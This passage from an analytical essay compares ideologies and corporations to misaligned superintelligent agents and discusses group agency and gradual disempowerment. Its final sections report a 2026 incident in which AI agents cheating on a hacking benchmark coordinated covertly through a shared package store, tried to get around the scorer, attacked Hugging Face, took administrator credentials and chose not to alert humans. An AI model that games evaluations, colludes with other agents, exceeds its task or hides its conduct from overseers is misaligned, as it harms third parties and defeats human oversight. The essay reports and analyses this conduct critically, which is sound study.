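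One reader objected that Lopez had left out the users' reasons. Someone who believes a sentient being is trapped and needs help will naturally post on its behalf. The reader argued that describing Christians as hosts of an infectious text would explain very little if it left out that they think the text is true. Lopez answered that a parasite is still a parasite when its host has good motives. That is true by definition, but the reader also pointed out that nobody can predict which ideas will spread without knowing why people choose to pass them on, and this applies to hypercreatures too.

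Raymond Douglas's follow-up, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the replicator is a pattern of information and the persona is only a symptom. A persona might sincerely want friendship while the pattern that produces it spreads in ways that harm users. Douglas predicted that distinct strains would develop for different routes of spread, such as long private relationships and public recruiting. He wrote that if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. A commenter doubted that political ideologies resemble these personas much, because ideologies broadly follow the interests of the groups that hold them, as one would expect of alliances.

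### Could a group be conscious?

An ideology could plan without feeling anything, as a chess program does. A group could also be conscious without being an agent, like the huge ghost that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines hanging over a football stadium, which feels only enthusiasm or disappointment and vanishes when the crowd goes home.

Hoel gives two arguments that group minds are possible. The first is that neurons work by passing signals, so other things that passed the same signals might also produce a mind. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a case like this, with every citizen of China acting as one neuron. The second argument starts from the view that a single mind already consists of smaller, mind-like parts. Surgeons once treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the brain's two halves, and researchers concluded that this split one stream of consciousness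 into two. If so, reconnecting the halves should merge the two streams, and a fast enough link between two people might merge theirs. Hoel acknowledges that more recent research has challenged the claim that the surgery creates two streams.

He then asks whether social media, which synchronises people's attention and keeps them exchanging words and pictures, could be such a link. He calls the idea wild and says there is no strong scientific evidence for group minds. Under integrated information theory, which he used to work on, consciousness belongs to a set of parts that is more integrated than any smaller set within it. The neurons in one head are far more closely connected than any two people online, so the theory seems to imply that people's minds are separate for now.

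### When demons stop being a metaphor

People can come to harm by treating ideas as beings even if no such beings exist. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan (2025) interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups on the edges of the rationalist community. Two of these groups came to believe they were dealing with demons. At one, Leverage Research, staff thought that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They first called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but over time many came to believe that the occult was real. Even deciding who would pick up the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about demons and magic. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

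Most of the people Brennan spoke to mainly blamed their group's beliefs, but the groups had other problems that could have caused much of the harm. Leverage's researchers lived together, kept their work secret even from one another, and depended on the organisation for friends, housing and therapy. Teams there with a practical goal, such as the one developing a cryptocurrency, tended to stay more functional than those that spent ten hours at a time debugging one another's minds. Brennan doesn't mention egregores, and nothing in the account suggests that using the word would have made matters worse.

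## Corporations as misaligned superintelligences

It is easier to check whether corporations are already misaligned superintelligences than whether ideologies can think, because a company, unlike the flat-Earth movement, keeps minutes of its board's decisions.

### One analogy, several lessons

In 2013 the writer Tim Maly read about an imaginary AI that people reward by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. It behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill the people and have the button pressed nonstop. In Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, Maly argued that we already have such an AI in the whole market of profit-seeking firms, not in any single company. For a long time firms made money mainly by inventing things that improved their customers' lives, so pursuing profit stayed close to human good without being the same thing. Then, he suggested,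 the market found that it could reshape the planet to suit itself. Maly admitted that he had put the argument together hastily.

Four years later, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wondered why such a clever machine would never question whether this was a good idea. He concluded that we are already surrounded by machines that lack this insight, and that "we just call them corporations". The people who run them can reflect on what they are doing, but capitalism doesn't reward them for doing so.

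Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, made a similar case that same month in a talk that Boing Boing (2017) billed as an angry tour of what went wrong with the twenty-first century. Stross calls corporations "slow AI". O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarized the talk as advice not to worry about AI, because corporations are already runaway artificial entities with a single goal.

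People who accept the analogy disagree about what follows from it. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger and that AI is a distraction. Others find it reassuring, since companies have made much of the world richer despite doing some harm, and AI might do the same. Still others hope to control AI with rules like the company law and regulation that keep companies in check. All of them assume that a company resembles an AI in the respects that matter for controlling it.

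### Whether a firm is an agent

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the best argument that a company can have a view of its own. The argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to recall a car, and agree to do so only if the brakes are dangerous and a recall would fix them.

| | Are the brakes dangerous? | Would a recall fix them? | Recall the car? |
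|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the board votes on each question separately, it concludes that the brakes are dangerous and that a recall would fix them, but refuses to recall the car. It could not sensibly explain this to a court or its own engineers. If it votes only on the two reasons and lets the decision follow, it recalls the car against the wishes of two of the three directors. If it votes only on the decision, it has to reject a finding that most directors accept.

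List and Pettit had already proved in 2002 that the problem is general. When questions are logically connected, no voting method that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee a consistent set of answers. A group that wants to stay consistent therefore needs views that don't just follow the majority opinion on each question. An organised group that forms such views, has goals and acts on both is a group agent, meaning that it meets the conditions for being an agent as a whole and not only through its members.

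This partly supports Guénon, who insisted that a collective is only the combined result of its members. The directors' votes and the board's procedure fully determine the board's view, so no spirit is needed to explain it. But the board can still reach a decision that most of its members oppose.

The argument fits boards and courts better than a firm whose founder decides everything. It also doesn't show that everything that happens in a company is the company's own action. The company with the useless weekly reports might be a group agent when it sets prices or opens a factory, but the reports are only a habit if nobody has ever asked the board to decide on them.

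A firm's goals are harder to pin down than its decisions. *The UFAI among us*, an early LessWrong post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", imagines an Apple employee named Joe who wants more money for himself. If Joe could bend Apple to his wishes, it would give him its money. Apple instead pursues money for Apple, so the post concludes that the company has somehow acquired its own version of Joe's desire. One reader answered that "money for Apple" really means money for Apple's shareholders, some of whom are saving for retirement. Another reply cited executive pay as evidence that the people at the top do bend companies to their wishes.

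Whether a firm is misaligned depends on whose goals we compare its own with. A tobacco company can serve its shareholders well while it kills its customers. Most large organisations are misaligned with somebody in this sense, and several readers of the post asked why its label shouldn't also cover governments and religions. The claim about corporations is striking because it calls them superintelligences.

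### How clever a firm is

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky took the word "superintelligence" literally and went through the abilities it implies. Companies do best on work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would still have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of players from the rest of the world, who discussed their moves on the internet and voted on them.

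Yudkowsky thinks company strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, and its share price may drop as soon as it announces something foolish. Companies also think no faster than their staff.

Corporations also put little effort into thinking better. Yudkowsky's example is the internal prediction market, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Very few firms have set one up, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A reader of *The UFAI among us* objected that a modern firm sent back to the 1950s would soon outmanoeuvre its competitors, even with 1950s technology. That may be true, but the firm took decades to learn the methods behind that advantage, whereas people fear that an AI might improve itself before anyone can respond.

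Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a simple model of what a company gains by asking more people for ideas. Each person suggests one idea, and its quality is a random draw from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The company uses the best idea. On average, the best idea scores about 111 with two people, 150 with a hundred, and 165 with a thousand.

| People asked | Average quality of the best idea | Figure Miles gives |
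|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 10 | 131 | – |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |

The figures Miles reads out from his simulation are too low for the spread he states and would fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12. His point about diminishing returns holds with either spread. The first nine extra people add 31 points, while the last nine hundred add only 15. An idea worth 165 is within human reach, since one person in about 1,700 would come up with something at least as good.

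The model also overestimates companies, as Miles says, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. If half of the variation in quality came from things they share, such as training and market reports, the best of a thousand ideas would average only 146. Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that an expert commentator took for a mistake and that a committee of Go players would probably have rejected.

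Yudkowsky's last difference between companies and the paperclip maximiser is loyalty. The maximiser is the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. Even a tobacco company's employees would balk at that, because they have families and consciences and can go to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, it would keep much of the benefit, while the people who arranged the killing would take the risk.

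A company is superhuman at some kinds of work and ordinary at others, and it falls well short of outperforming the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### What a likeness can prove

In his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander accepted part of Chiang's comparison. He agreed that companies and future AIs may both push relentlessly towards one target, and may know what people value without acting on it. For example, everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to do anything about it.

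Alexander denied that this likeness makes fears about AI absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, he wrote, but nobody would argue that stars are therefore the real fusion plants and that no one will ever build another kind. He also disputed Chiang's claim that the fear came from technology billionaires who imagine a machine as ruthless as themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest in it.

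Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to illustrate it, so whether AI is dangerous didn't affect his argument. That describes most of the essay fairly, and it ends by asking companies to reconsider how they behave. But Chiang also wrote that the doomsayers' fears, though probably genuine, need not "reflect a real threat", and Alexander was entitled to answer that. Chiang hasn't softened his view since. *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, in The New York Times, quoted his 2021 remark that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism. He also told Perrigo, a journalist at Time, that it was "jarring" to hear people discuss self-improving superintelligence as something that will happen.

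Alexander's objection applies equally to people who find the analogy comforting. Governments can control companies largely because companies are slow, depend on people who may refuse an order, and face rivals and regulators about as clever as they are. An AI could be as single-minded as a company and have none of these limits.

Another of Alexander's readers argued that the character of companies is part of the AI problem, because the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies that put profit first.

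### When the staff are machines

Miles left companies that use AI out of his comparison because including them would have made it circular. By 2026, excluding them was no longer realistic, at least for the companies that build AI. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output, but a workday measures effort, much of which may produce no results.

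Jungco reports that OpenAI also says its agents can now handle research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, if the tasks are well defined. That condition suggests the company still needs people to decide what is worth studying and to frame the questions.

Many of Yudkowsky's and Miles's replies assume human staff, and they weaken as AI takes over more of a company's work. AI workers can act faster than people, so regulators could lose some of the time they now have to respond to a company. Yudkowsky observed that a company can't improve the basic workings of its employees' minds, but an AI company can train better models, using its current ones to help with the research. In Miles's model, the mean and spread of the quality of ideas depended on human ability, and a better AI could raise both. A company could also ask a million copies of an AI for ideas, though the copies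 would probably resemble one another more than human colleagues do, so the millionth might add very little.

Rivals and governments would still limit what a single company could do, especially if they had AI workers too. These limits protect people only as long as those rivals and governments still serve people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures might stop serving people if AI makes them less dependent on people. These institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. A company that treats its workers too badly loses them, and a government needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. If AI can meet these needs more cheaply, institutions can neglect people and still function. Voters and consumers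 would also lose influence, since people without wages have less to spend and a state that draws its revenue from AI has less reason to listen to voters. This could happen without any AI rebelling, if each company or ministry replaces people to keep up with its competitors, as in a Moloch trap.

This supplies a mechanism that Maly's essay lacked. If profit stayed close to human good because companies needed human workers and customers, the two could separate once that need ended. This is still a forecast, and some evidence counts against a simple version of it. Pensioners do no paid work, yet many governments look after them well, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. But nobody has seen a society in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

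### The Board

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gave an early view of how AI workers behave in large numbers. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. Agents looking for ways to cheat found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

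In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that these agents produced a new entity, which he calls the Board to distinguish it from the message board they wrote on. Nobody designed it, it outlasted individual agents, its members had different roles, and, most importantly, agents treated what came from it as a reason to act. Grinbaum says this amounts to less than corporate agency, since the Board had no fixed membership and no unified way of making decisions. List and Pettit's directors, by contrast, had a decision procedure.

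His main source is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), carried out for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research. It supports much of his description. Agents developed signals for "hold" and "veto" and often obeyed them. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another vetoed it. The first organiser passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Some agents set up scripts to report on the automated scorer after those agents had submitted their answers and stopped running, when the information could help only the others.

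The evidence that the Board had authority is weaker. Grinbaum quotes the report as saying that agents saw the message board as a "reasonable authority", but the phrase comes from an AI program's summary of why agents hadn't alerted humans, based on three to six cases. He also emphasizes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective". That agent later tried to delay its sacrifice by two hours and gave in only when another agent pressured it, and the investigators couldn't confirm that it carried out the sacrifice.

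Self-interest explains much of the rest. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. Many of those that took risks for the group believed they had already spoiled their own chances. The agent that invented the reporting scripts deleted its own before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the AI programs they used to read the transcripts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

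The group was also not especially wise. Within hours it had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as success, and an agent could have passed by submitting one. But the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and punish cheating, so they spent days trying to get around a check that didn't exist. About 95% of them were copies of the same model, and copies are of little use for a second opinion if they all make the same mistake.

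The incident weakens Yudkowsky's point about staff who refuse to go along. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one declined to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. The few that considered telling a human didn't do it. A company planning something similar with 700 human employees would have to worry about whistleblowers.

A company's AI workers can disobey it, though, so the company does not necessarily act as a single agent. These agents were cheating on OpenAI's own test, and by 13 July they had obtained administrator credentials for its package store. They cooperated with one another far more readily than with OpenAI.
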